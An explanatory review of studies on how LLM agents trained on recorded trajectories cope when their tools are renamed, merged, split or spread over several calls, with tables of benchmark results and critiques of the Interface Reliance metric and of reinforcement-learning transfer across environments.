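Gu and colleagues also examined what agents wrote after the actions were renamed. In one episode that uses synonyms, a trained agent has to find a men's dress shirt in WebShop. The prompt lists `find` and `press` as the only valid actions. The agent writes `click[delft]` to choose an option, and the environment returns an error message stating that `click` is invalid and that the agent should use `press`. The agent then writes `click[xx-large]`.

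The agent seems to know how to shop, since it is selecting options for the shirt. But it moves on to the size without retrying the rejected option, as if the first selection had gone through. An agent in ALFWorld does the same. Its task is to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It writes `go to desk 1`, receives an instruction to use `navigate to`, and then writes `go to drawer 1`.

To find out how common this is, Gu and colleagues counted calls to the old names. Each cell below gives the average number per task, with synonyms first and symbols second:

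| Trained model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | WebShop | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 5.51 / 2.08 | 13.22 / 14.27 | 4.02 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 1.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.76 / 1.23 | 8.27 / 11.37 | 1.45 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.83 / 0.39 | 3.69 / 6.70 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 2.31 / 9.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.29 / 0.28 | 3.90 / 5.31 | 0.39 / 0.01 | 1.21 / 0.62 |

Untrained models averaged at most 0.02 calls to old action names per task in ALFWorld and at most 0.27 in SciWorld. This is strong evidence that the trained models learned the old names from the recordings. AgentGym normally allows 30 turns for a SciWorld task, so the trained Gemma3-4B would have used nearly half of them on commands that no longer worked.

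BIRD is an exception. Its only name change is to the label that opens a block of database code, from `sql` to `query`. Programmers commonly use `sql`, and untrained models often used it even after the change. The untrained Gemma3-4B averaged 6.91 calls per task labeled `sql` when the label should have been `query`. A model can therefore keep using a name because of its general training, without having been trained on recordings of agents.

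In WebShop, the trained Gemma3-4B scored 50.6 with synonyms but 75.0 with symbols, even though `press` is much easier to understand than `z2`. Calls to the old names also explain this gap, since the model made about four per task with synonyms and almost none with symbols. Perhaps a synonym's familiar meaning leads the model back to the old name, while a strange symbol makes it check the list of actions.

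SciWorld has the opposite pattern. All four trained models used the old action names more often and scored lower with symbols than with synonyms. Looking up the right one of 26 symbols is much harder than choosing between `z1` and `z2`.

Renaming actions can evidently disrupt an agent's behaviour even when it adopts the new names, so use of the old names does not explain all of the lost points. When symbols replaced the action names in WebShop, the trained Gemma3-12B almost never called the old names but still lost about ten points. In an AgentBench example, an agent asked how many medals the United States won correctly uses the new label `Reply` but never queries the database. It answers with the column heading "Total", then invents further questions from the user and answers those too.

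### Measuring preference for the old names

The score tests give the agent no choice of names. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues offered both the original names and their synonyms, told the agent that they were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. They summarise the result as Interface Reliance (IR):

IR = exp[(1/K) × sum over the K tasks of log((n_ori + α) ÷ (n_syn + α))]

n_ori is the number of times the agent used original names in one task, and n_syn is the number of times it used synonyms. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means the agent had no overall preference, and a higher value means it preferred the original names.

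Suppose an agent makes two purchases in WebShop. In the first, it uses `search` and `click` seven times in total and never uses the synonyms. In the second, it uses an original name once and synonyms three times.

| Purchase | Original names | Synonyms | Ratio with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 0 | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |

The formula takes the geometric mean of the ratios, so IR = √(8 × 0.5) = 2. An ordinary average would be 4.25, mostly because of the first purchase. Agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, so such extreme ratios are common. In BabyAI, for example, GPT-3.5 often used an original name 20 times in one task and never in another.

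A model may also prefer the name that comes first in the prompt, so Gu and colleagues ran every test once in each order and combined the results. The main text describes averaging the counts from the two runs, while the appendix describes averaging the logarithms of the ratios, which can give a slightly different value.

The results for AgentBench include some very high values for AgentLM:

| Model | ALFWorld | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | WebShop |
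|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 2.72 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1.23 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| AgentLM-13B | 15.50 | 1.23 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| AgentLM-70B | 9.91 | 2.20 | 1.03 | 3.90 | 0.93 |

When an agent never uses the new names, its IR for a task with α at 1 is the number of times it used the original names plus one, so longer episodes produce higher values. AgentLM-13B's IR of 15.5 in ALFWorld therefore does not mean that it used the original names 15.5 times as often as the new ones. Its IR also changes with α, to 29.8 at 0.5 and 8.3 at 2. All three values are close to what an agent would get if it used the original names 14 or 15 times per task and the new ones almost never. The preference for the original names is real and nearly total, but comparing its size with that in an environment with shorter episodes would be misleading.

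These names are also only the labels `THOUGHT` and `ACTION`. The 15.5 is evidence that AgentLM-13B learned a fixed reply format. It does not measure whether the model understands `go to` or `take`.

Another weakness is that AgentLM is based on Llama 2, while the models without that agent training in the table are GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-14B. In the operating-system environment, GPT-3.5 preferred the original names more strongly than AgentLM-13B did. Without a test of Llama 2 itself, the table can't show how much of AgentLM's preference came from its agent training.

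The AgentGym results avoid this problem because they include the same models before and after training:

| Environment | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.53 → 2.65 | 0.79 → 3.94 |
| ALFWorld | 0.99 → 4.37 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 1.02 → 1.13 |
| BabyAI | 1.05 → 1.55 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 0.98 → 1.11 |
| Weather | 0.96 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 1.69 | 1.05 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.93 |
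| Maze | 0.96 → 1.22 | 0.96 → 1.15 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| Wordle | 1.03 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

In SciWorld, all four models went from preferring the synonyms to strongly preferring the original names. Together with the scores and the calls that used the old names, this is convincing evidence that training caused the models to rely on SciWorld's commands. The effect is also consistent in ALFWorld, but it is much smaller for the Qwen models.

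### Why IR can be 1 when scores collapse

AgentLM-13B has an IR of exactly 1.00 in AgentBench's WebShop, where renaming the actions cut its score from 61.2 to about 4. Gu and colleagues read values near 1 as a sign of a weak preference and suggest that meaning largely guides behaviour in such environments. That explanation is hard to accept for AgentLM-13B, given how far its score fell when only the names changed.

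At least three kinds of behaviour would produce an IR of 1:

- The agent uses both names equally often. It may accept `select` when the prompt lists it beside the familiar `click`, which shows what it means, and still fail when `select` appears alone.
- The agent always uses whichever name comes first. If it uses the original name four times in one run and the synonym four times in the run with the reversed order, the preferences cancel out.
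- The agent uses neither name. With both counts at zero, the ratio is (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 1, so an agent that produces nothing but malformed replies appears to have no preference.

The published averages don't distinguish between these cases, but the raw counts for each order would. Until those are reported, a high IR is good evidence that an agent favors the old names. An IR near 1 is poor evidence that the agent can work without those names, which only a test with them removed can establish.

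### How reliance changes during training

Developers often save several versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best score. To test whether this selection favours brittle agents, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over AgentInstruct, the recordings used to train AgentLM. After each pass, they tested the model in two AgentBench environments with the original action names and both sets of new names.

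In the database environment, the first training passes raised the original score and IR but lowered the scores under the new names. A developer who saw only the original score would have thought the model was simply improving. With more training, the scores under the new names recovered, the gap narrowed and IR fell slightly. A model may therefore learn the names first and more about what the actions do later.

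The recovery was weaker in the operating-system environment and appeared mainly when the actions were renamed with meaningless symbols. This doesn't fit well with Gu and colleagues' suggestion that shortcuts are harder to overcome when the names have no meaning. The result is more like that of Gemma3-4B in WebShop, where synonyms caused more trouble than symbols.

The models showed no such recovery on SciWorld. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B for eight passes over its recordings, and the gap between the original and rewritten versions stayed large throughout for both models. Their IR also stayed high, and Gemma3-4B's was higher than Qwen3-8B's. Neither training longer nor stopping early can therefore be relied on to avoid the problem.

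Developers should test each saved version of an agent with renamed actions as well as the original ones, because two versions with similar scores on the original interface may differ greatly in how they handle a small change to it.

### The number of tools and the amount of data

Gu and colleagues suggest that an agent learns what actions mean when it has few of them to learn and plenty of recordings to learn from. When it has many actions and little data, it falls back on memorising strings. They compare the environments by number of recordings, average length and number of functions, meaning the names that the rewrite replaces:

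| Environment | Recordings | Average turns | Functions | Recordings per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentGym** | | | | |
| BIRD | 3,000 | 1.0 | 1 | 3,000 |
| WebShop | 3,930 | 5.1 | 2 | 1,965 |
| ALFWorld | 2,420 | 13.3 | 13 | 186 |
| TextCraft | 374 | 8.0 | 3 | 125 |
| SciWorld | 2,120 | 19.9 | 26 | 82 |
| Weather | 311 | 5.5 | 19 | 16 |
| **AgentBench** | | | | |
| Database | 538 | 4.1 | 2 | 269 |
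| WebShop | 351 | 7.4 | 2 | 176 |
| ALFWorld | 336 | 27.0 | 2 | 168 |
| Knowledge graph | 324 | 12.1 | 7 | 46 |

Some of the results fit this explanation well. SciWorld has the most commands and the largest losses, while BIRD has one command name, 3,000 recordings and almost no loss after training. The two versions of WebShop also fit, since the models trained on AgentGym's data had 11 times as many shopping recordings as AgentLM and kept most of their score.

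Other results do not fit this explanation. In Weather, trained agents made almost no calls to the old function names, and Qwen3-8B scored about the same with the new ones. Weather should produce more memorisation than SciWorld, because it has 19 functions and only 311 recordings. AgentLM's preference for the original interface was strongest in AgentBench's ALFWorld, where the rewrite covers only two labels.

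Weather's tools have long, descriptive names. For example, `get_historical_rain` becomes `fetch_past_rainfall`, which keeps most of the old name's meaning and some of its wording. The agent uses each of these tools only once or twice, whereas in SciWorld it repeats short commands throughout a long experiment. How often a name appears in training may therefore matter more than the number of names.

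The evidence is correlational, because Gu and colleagues did not vary the amount of data or the number of tools within one environment. The environments also differ in episode length, difficulty and type of rewrite. On WebShop, AgentLM and the AgentGym-trained models differ in base model as well as training data. AgentLM is built on Llama 2, from 2023, and the others on much stronger models from 2025. Gemma3-4B trained on the same 3,930 shopping recordings as Qwen3-8B but lost six times as many points on average, so model strength matters.

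An experiment could separate these causes by training three copies of the same model on 350, 1,000 and 3,900 WebShop recordings, then testing each with renamed actions. If the explanation is right, the copy trained on the fewest recordings should lose the largest share of its score.

### Results from other groups

Two later studies tested similar changes independently. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, built a simulated map service with 12 tools for finding places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 880 new tasks. The places and phone numbers are random strings, so the model has to use the tools rather than answer from memory.

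The tests change the tool names in several ways. For example, `search_map_coordinates` might gain a word (`search_for_map_coordinates`), be replaced by a synonym (`lookup_location_latlong`), or become a random identifier (`Tool_c3d8`). In another test, a familiar tool keeps its name, but its new description rules out the old use, and a new tool does that job. An agent that reads the descriptions should switch to the new tool.

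Lv and colleagues found that the supervised agent relied on familiar names more than the agent with reinforcement training, which made fewer invalid calls and kept more of its accuracy. The test with the misleading familiar name was especially difficult for supervised agents:

| Model | Misleading familiar name | Message to use another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −29.8 | −8.5 |
| Supervised, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 |
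| Supervised, 400 steps | −53.9 | −45.4 |
| Supervised, 600 steps | −51.3 | −46.4 |
| Supervised, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 |

The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the unaltered environment. A trained agent starts with higher accuracy and so can lose more, which may explain part of the difference from the untrained model. Lv and colleagues describe robustness as declining during training, but the loss in the first column is largest after 200 steps and then shrinks. The numbers look more like Gu and colleagues' database result, in which reliance rose early and then partly fell back.

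In the second column, the environment rejects a tool as obsolete and recommends another. In Lv and colleagues' case studies, supervised agents treat this message as a successful result, invent the information they expected, and continue with their plan. The same mistake could explain why the agent in Gu and colleagues' WebShop episode chose a size after the environment had rejected its previous click. Successful recordings contain few rejections, so an agent that imitates them gets little practice responding to them.

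The closest replication, *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026), tested AgentLM-7B, the smallest model in the family, in WebShop with `search` and `click` renamed to `find` and `press`. The model's reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5, a collapse very similar to the one Gu and colleagues found with AgentLM-13B. The effect therefore appears with more than one model size, pair of synonyms and research group's software.

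But Tajdini and colleagues also ran the released model behind an adapter that replaces the action names with neutral identifiers such as `function_01`, and it scored 75.7. AgentLM-13B had scored only 3.1 when Gu and colleagues replaced the names with `z1` and `z2`. The two experiments use different model sizes and identifiers, and `function_01` looks more like a command than `z1` does. The adapter may also have accepted the original names, which Gu and colleagues' wrapper rejects. If the model scored 75.7 by using the new identifiers, AgentLM can follow an unfamiliar name in the prompt, and it has trouble with `press` because it tends to use a similar word it knows well instead.

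Tajdini and colleagues then trained the model further to make the same choices when the actions had different neutral names. Its score with `find` and `press` rose to 76.0, although it had not trained on those two words. The 7-billion-parameter model could therefore shop under new names, and its earlier collapse came from how it had been trained. When the researchers swapped the names, so that each suggested the other action, the model scored zero both before and after the extra training. The model no longer needed the original words, but it still chose actions based on what their names suggested.

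## Changing how tools are divided and called

Besides renaming an agent's tools, a developer can provide the same functions as ten tools or as one, and can make a single action take one call or five. Yinhong Liu, Zhili Tan and colleagues tested such changes in September 2026 in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They call it schema bias when an agent's success depends on which of several equivalent tool schemas it receives.

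Most of their tests use models that had no training on the tools, so the results show how much an interface's design matters before a model is trained on it. Another experiment trains one model on either a single schema or a mixture of schemas.

### Nine ways to rewrite one tool

The paper's first example is a tool called `modify_order`. Suppose it takes an order number, a delivery method and a quantity. To change order W482 to two items with express delivery, the agent writes `modify_order(order_id="W482", delivery="express", quantity=2)`. The nine kinds of rewrite, which the paper calls operators, would change this call as follows:

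| Operator | What the agent does to make the same change |
|---|---|
| **Merging or splitting tools** | |
| Merge | calls `execute`, the shop's only tool, with `operation="modify_order"` and arguments such as `modify_order::quantity=2` |
| Split | calls `modify_order_delivery_express`, which takes only the order number and quantity |
| **Altering one tool's form** | |
| Nest arguments | puts the three arguments inside one object called `options` |
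| Rename | calls `orders_modify_order`, or a meaningless name such as `fn_1748c5` |
| Strip descriptions | makes the original call without having read an explanation of the tool |
| Reorder arguments | makes the original call after reading a definition that lists the quantity first |
| **Spreading one action over several calls** | |
| Transaction | calls `begin_modify_order`, sets each argument in a separate call, then calls `commit_modify_order` |
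| Reference resolution | asks another tool for the code that stands for "express", then passes that code to `modify_order` |
| Schema discovery | calls `list_methods` to see the functions for orders, then calls `invoke` with the name and arguments of one |

Most operators come in several versions. A split can also be based on numeric range, with one tool for quantities below ten and another for larger ones. The study has 32 variants, including the original schema.

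A program between the agent and the environment decodes each call, or series of calls, into a native action, which is the original function with its arguments. All the versions in the table decode to the same order change. To check a new schema, Liu, Tan and colleagues translate a task's correct actions into it and run them. The schema passes only if the decoded actions and the final state of the environment match the originals. About 50,000 of these checks found three errors in the translation code before testing began and none afterwards.

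Equivalent schemas can achieve the same results, but some may be harder to use. The transaction form turns one call into five. A model that gets each call right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 77% of such transactions. Some of the measured bias therefore comes from the extra calls. The renaming tests in the previous section avoid this problem because they don't change the number of turns.

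### Results in twelve simulated domains

The main test has 2,748 requests in 12 simulated domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation, with 168 functions in total. Of these requests, 585 need one call and the rest need two to six. An attempt succeeds only if the agent carries out exactly the required actions. An invalid call returns an error message, and the agent can try again. Nine open models were tested with all 32 schemas, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, were tested with 13.

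Most changes to a single tool's form had little effect. Nesting the arguments, reordering them or removing the descriptions changed no open model's score by more than four points. Meaningless function names cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but changed the other eight models' scores by at most three points. Splitting tools was also mostly harmless, even when it produced about ten times as many.

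Merging did more damage. Liu, Tan and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points when all the functions in a domain become one tool, although their model-by-model figures give a median of 17. The losses vary greatly between models and depend on how the merged tool takes its arguments:

| Model | Original tools | Merged, prefixed arguments | Merged, one shared object | Merged, one object per function |
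|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77 | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83 | −4 | −61 | −6 |

The first score column shows the success rate, and the others show the change in percentage points. Gemma-4-12B failed every task when the merged tool used prefixed arguments, mostly because it kept retrying or asking for clarification until it ran out of turns. It did almost as well as with the original tools when it could choose a function by filling in that function's own object, but Qwen3-4B had its worst result with that form.

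Every model, including the newest, did worse with the shared object. In the paper's example, this object lists the arguments of all the functions together without showing which function needs which. The models may therefore have had less information than with the original tools, so part of the loss may be due to missing information rather than the change in format.

Which functions share a tool also affects success. In one comparison, 12 merged tools with neutral names such as `group_01` covered all 168 functions. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 60% of tasks when each tool contained functions from one domain and on 14% when the functions were mixed at random. Giving the tools informative names added at most ten percentage points for any model.

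Liu, Tan and colleagues reran the tests and executed invalid calls whenever they could decode them, to find out whether models chose the wrong action or only wrote it in the wrong form. With fully merged tools, Qwen3-30B-A3B regained 69 points, almost everything it had lost. The model had usually made the right decision but called a function such as `modify_order` directly, although only `execute` existed. This resembles the calls to old names in the renaming tests, but here the original name still appears in the prompt as a value of `operation`, so the model may have copied it from there.

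### Actions that take several calls

Some multi-call forms caused near-total failure. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. The two Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84% with these forms, so the problem is much smaller in the newest open models. Extra calls are not always harmful, since models that could use the extra lookup in reference resolution did at least as well as with the original tools.

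Six of the seven older models could usually follow the schema-discovery procedure when asked to make one isolated call, but they scored only 3% to 29% with it on the full tasks. A short check of whether a model can call a new tool is therefore a poor predictor of its performance. Ranking the schemas by difficulty using 36 isolated instructions gave an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the full results across the nine models, compared with 0.81 using a sample of 100 real tasks.

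Both closed models' success rates varied by 32 points across the 13 schemas. Their rates were lowest when the schema presented all 168 functions at once, either in 12 merged tools or as separate tools with prefixed names. With separate tools, the length of the list probably explains the low scores rather than the prefixes, because Qwen3-4B scored 70% on the long list with prefixed names and 71% with the original names. The closed models were not tested on the long list with the original names.

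### Real benchmarks

Liu, Tan and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop; BFCL, a test of function calling; AutomationBench, which uses business software; and MCP-Atlas, which uses tools from Model Context Protocol servers. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B's scores changed, in points:

| Schema | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
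|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| Fully merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| One merged tool per class | −2 | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| Nested arguments | +4 | +3 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| No descriptions | +2 | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
| Schema discovery | −8 | −1 | +2 | −5 | −9 |

Merging tools is again the most damaging change, so the effect is not limited to the simulated domains. The airline test has only 50 tasks, and most of the score differences there could be due to chance.

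Surprisingly, full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by one point in the simulated domains but by 67 on BFCL. One likely reason is that an invalid call in the simulated domains produced an error message that the model could learn from, while the benchmark software dropped the call without returning an error. The benchmarks' tools and tasks also differ from the simulated ones, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

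Scores on BFCL fell by 23 points without tool descriptions, so even a surface change can lower scores substantially when the names alone don't explain the tools.

### Training on one schema or several

Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 new requests from eight of the 12 domains, comparing supervised training on correct sequences of calls with reinforcement learning. Each method used either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas, which included the original tools, the fully merged ones and all three multi-call forms. They also tried adding one sentence to the prompt, without any training, to explain how to call the tools.

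| Schema | Untrained | Added sentence | Supervised, original | Supervised, mixed | Reinforcement, original | Reinforcement, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | – | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36 | +28 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| One merged tool per class | 66 | +1 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Split by number range | 76 | +1 | −9 | −7 | +5 | +5 |
| Prefixed names | 70 | 0 | +3 | +1 | +7 | +6 |
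| No descriptions | 78 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |
| Transaction | 28 | +6 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | +3 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | +45 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |

Supervised training on the original schema raised the score by two points when the model was tested with the original tools, but the same model lost 26 points when each class of functions became one tool. An evaluation that used only the original schema would miss this loss. Reinforcement learning on the original schema raised the score by five points with the original tools and by two to 11 points with the others. This modest improvement therefore depended little on the training interface, but the model was still largely unable to use the transaction and schema-discovery forms.

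Training on the mixture fixed the poor performance on the hard schemas it contained. Reinforcement learning did this without lowering scores on the other schemas, but supervised training lowered scores on several that had worked well.

The size of those supervised losses is uncertain, because the score with the original tools ranged from 42% to 84% across four training runs that differed only in their random seed. The training requests also followed a template, while the test requests were longer and more conversational. In a separate experiment with 2,000 demonstrations, training on conversational requests led to an average score of 70% across ten schemas, compared with 47% for templated requests. Better supervised data might therefore avoid much of the loss.

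The success of reinforcement learning also depended on its settings. With an earlier mixture of six schemas, the model reached 75% on schema discovery when there was no penalty for moving away from its starting point, but only 25% with a small penalty.

### How far the repairs transfer

In a further experiment, Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on seven kinds of change, this time only with supervised training, and tested it on others:

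| Schemas in the test | Change from untrained model, in points |
|---|---|
| The trained changes | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| New operators | −2.4 |
| New ways of organising functions by class | +1.2 |

The stronger version splits a range of numbers among more tools than the training schema did. The agent evidently applied what it had learned to variations on a familiar change, but it gained almost nothing on new kinds of change.

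The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that training repairs a schema variant "only when that variant appears in the training data". Some of the paper's other results contradict this. Supervised training on transactions alone raised the score with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%, although neither form was in the training data. Each figure averages only two runs, but the increases are large.

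One possible reason is that having to comply with one unfamiliar form may teach a model to pay closer attention to the schema in general. In a related experiment, with single runs of reinforcement learning on transactions, the model reached 49% on schema discovery when the environment rejected invalid calls during training, but only 8% when the environment executed them anyway.

The repairs carried over fairly well to the four domains left out of training. In those domains, reinforcement learning kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% of its gain on schema discovery, compared with 43% and 67% for supervised training.

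The gains carried over much less to the four existing benchmarks. After reinforcement learning on the mixture, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 3.0 points on the rewritten schemas that were in its training data and 0.3 points on the others. With the original tools, it scored ten points lower on MCP-Atlas. It scored higher on both parts of τ²-bench, but the trained model also played the customer in that benchmark, so the improvement may not come entirely from better tool use.

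### Other tests of altered tools

An independent study supports the finding that one large tool is a poor design, but suggests that some merging can help. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) grouped the same functions into eight to ten tools, four, two or one. It gave 81 tasks, such as preparing a house for the night, to nine models small enough to run on local hardware.

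| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. But these tools also combine several steps into one call. A single call can put a whole room into night mode, so setting up the house for the night takes three calls, compared with eight under the finest division and five with one or two tools. The advantage of the four-tool version may therefore come as much from needing fewer calls as from having fewer tools.

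Changes to wording alone usually do little harm. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. Typing errors and paraphrases of requests, tool descriptions or argument descriptions together lowered each model's score by less than five points on average. Misleading information about tools lowered scores by about 40 points. For example, the prompt might offer a second tool named as if it were fast or cheap but described as the opposite, and models often chose it by name. Misleading information makes the task itself harder, so its effect is not comparable with that of rewording that keeps the meaning.

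*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) likewise found that extra tools with similar descriptions caused most of the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's performance, while changes to descriptions and argument names had a smaller effect.

### Why new names do little harm here

Giving tools meaningless names lowered most models' scores in this study by three points or less, whereas Gu and colleagues found that agents trained on one environment's trajectories could lose most of their score when its actions were renamed. These results are compatible because a model that has never used a tool has to read the schema to find out what to call, so any clearly described name will do. After training on many recordings, a model can write the usual name from memory without checking the schema.

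Tool descriptions help explain the small losses. Liu, Tan and colleagues point out that a tool's name and description usually carry the same information, so a model can rely on either. *Live API-Bench* (2025) supports this. Replacing function and argument names with labels such as `func_12` reduced performance by only about 3% in a set of 1,200 tools with detailed descriptions. In two other sets, where the tools were more generic and their descriptions harder to interpret, performance fell nearly to zero.

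*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models often call plausible tools that don't exist, because they follow naming conventions from their initial training. Renaming the real tools to match those conventions improved results by up to 17% without further training.

Agent training can strengthen such habits through repetition. The SciWorld recordings that Gu and colleagues used contain roughly 1,600 uses of each command on average. In the schema-bias experiment, each function appeared only about 100 times over two passes through the data. The smaller number of repetitions may explain why supervised training on the original schema did not make Qwen3-4B more sensitive to prefixed names. Another possible reason is that adding a prefix is a mild change that keeps the old name intact.

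As the renaming tests suggested, imitating successful examples can weaken an agent's response to errors. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks in which the first tool call always failed. The version without further training still succeeded on about 37% of the tasks, and the version trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on about 32%. The version trained with supervised learning succeeded on only 2%, although it did about as well as the others when nothing went wrong.

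Lv and colleagues found that their supervised agents struggled with new tool names but coped well when the keyword `arguments` in the call format became `args` or `parameters`. Training on an interface can evidently make an agent dependent on one part of it but still flexible about another.

The closest comparison with Gu and colleagues' symbol test would be to train Qwen3-4B on the original schema alone and then test it with meaningless function names. Liu, Tan and colleagues built both the training set and the renamed schema but do not report a result for that combination.

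## Gains from reinforcement learning inside and outside the training environment

Moving an agent from a web shop to a simulated kitchen changes its goals, rules and commands at once, while renaming or regrouping its tools leaves its tasks the same. In two detailed studies from early 2026, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters improved greatly in the environment where they were trained with reinforcement learning, but their performance elsewhere changed little and sometimes declined. Some larger models, and models trained in many environments, have improved more in environments they were not trained in.

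### One training environment, five tests

For *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, using the AgentGym-RL software. They then tested each trained model in all five of their environments and averaged eight attempts at every task. Four of the environments are familiar from earlier sections. In the fifth, SearchQA, the agent answers quiz questions with the help of a search engine. The table gives the 7B model's scores:

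| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Gain where trained | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
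| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

Across the five training environments, the 7B model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points outside it. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively.

The gains outside the training environment are small but fairly consistent. Together, the two models beat their untrained versions in 28 of the 40 tests. But more than 60% of the 7B model's net gain in these tests comes from BabyAI, where all four agents trained in other environments improved. BabyAI's reward falls with every step, so shorter episodes alone can raise the score.

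Training in SearchQA produced the largest gain outside a training environment, raising the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one published example, the untrained model searches for the shopper's whole request and picks the wrong kind of item, while the agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right product. Writing a good query is useful in both environments. Both also name the action `search`, but the shared name probably explains little by itself, because the agent trained in WebShop gained only two points in SearchQA.

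Transfer to ALFWorld was harder. Training in SearchQA lowered the 7B model's ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives an agent new to the environment no hint about the right command. Turn limits may also have contributed, since the SearchQA agent trained with at most five turns per task and ALFWorld's household tasks usually take more.

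### From easy tasks to hard ones

Within one environment, the gains carried over much better. The Fudan researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them, then trained on one group and tested on both. These are the 7B model's scores on the hard test tasks:

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
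|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone produced 64% to 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. This is strong evidence that the agents did not simply memorise tasks. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from shopping skill and how much from fluency with the shop's commands, because easy and hard requests use the same two commands.

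The researchers also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, but the evidence for this is modest. That order produced the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

### Several environments in turn

Developers could also train an agent in one environment after another. Across all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments, the 7B model lost an average of only two points in the first environment while training in the second. The largest loss was nine points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

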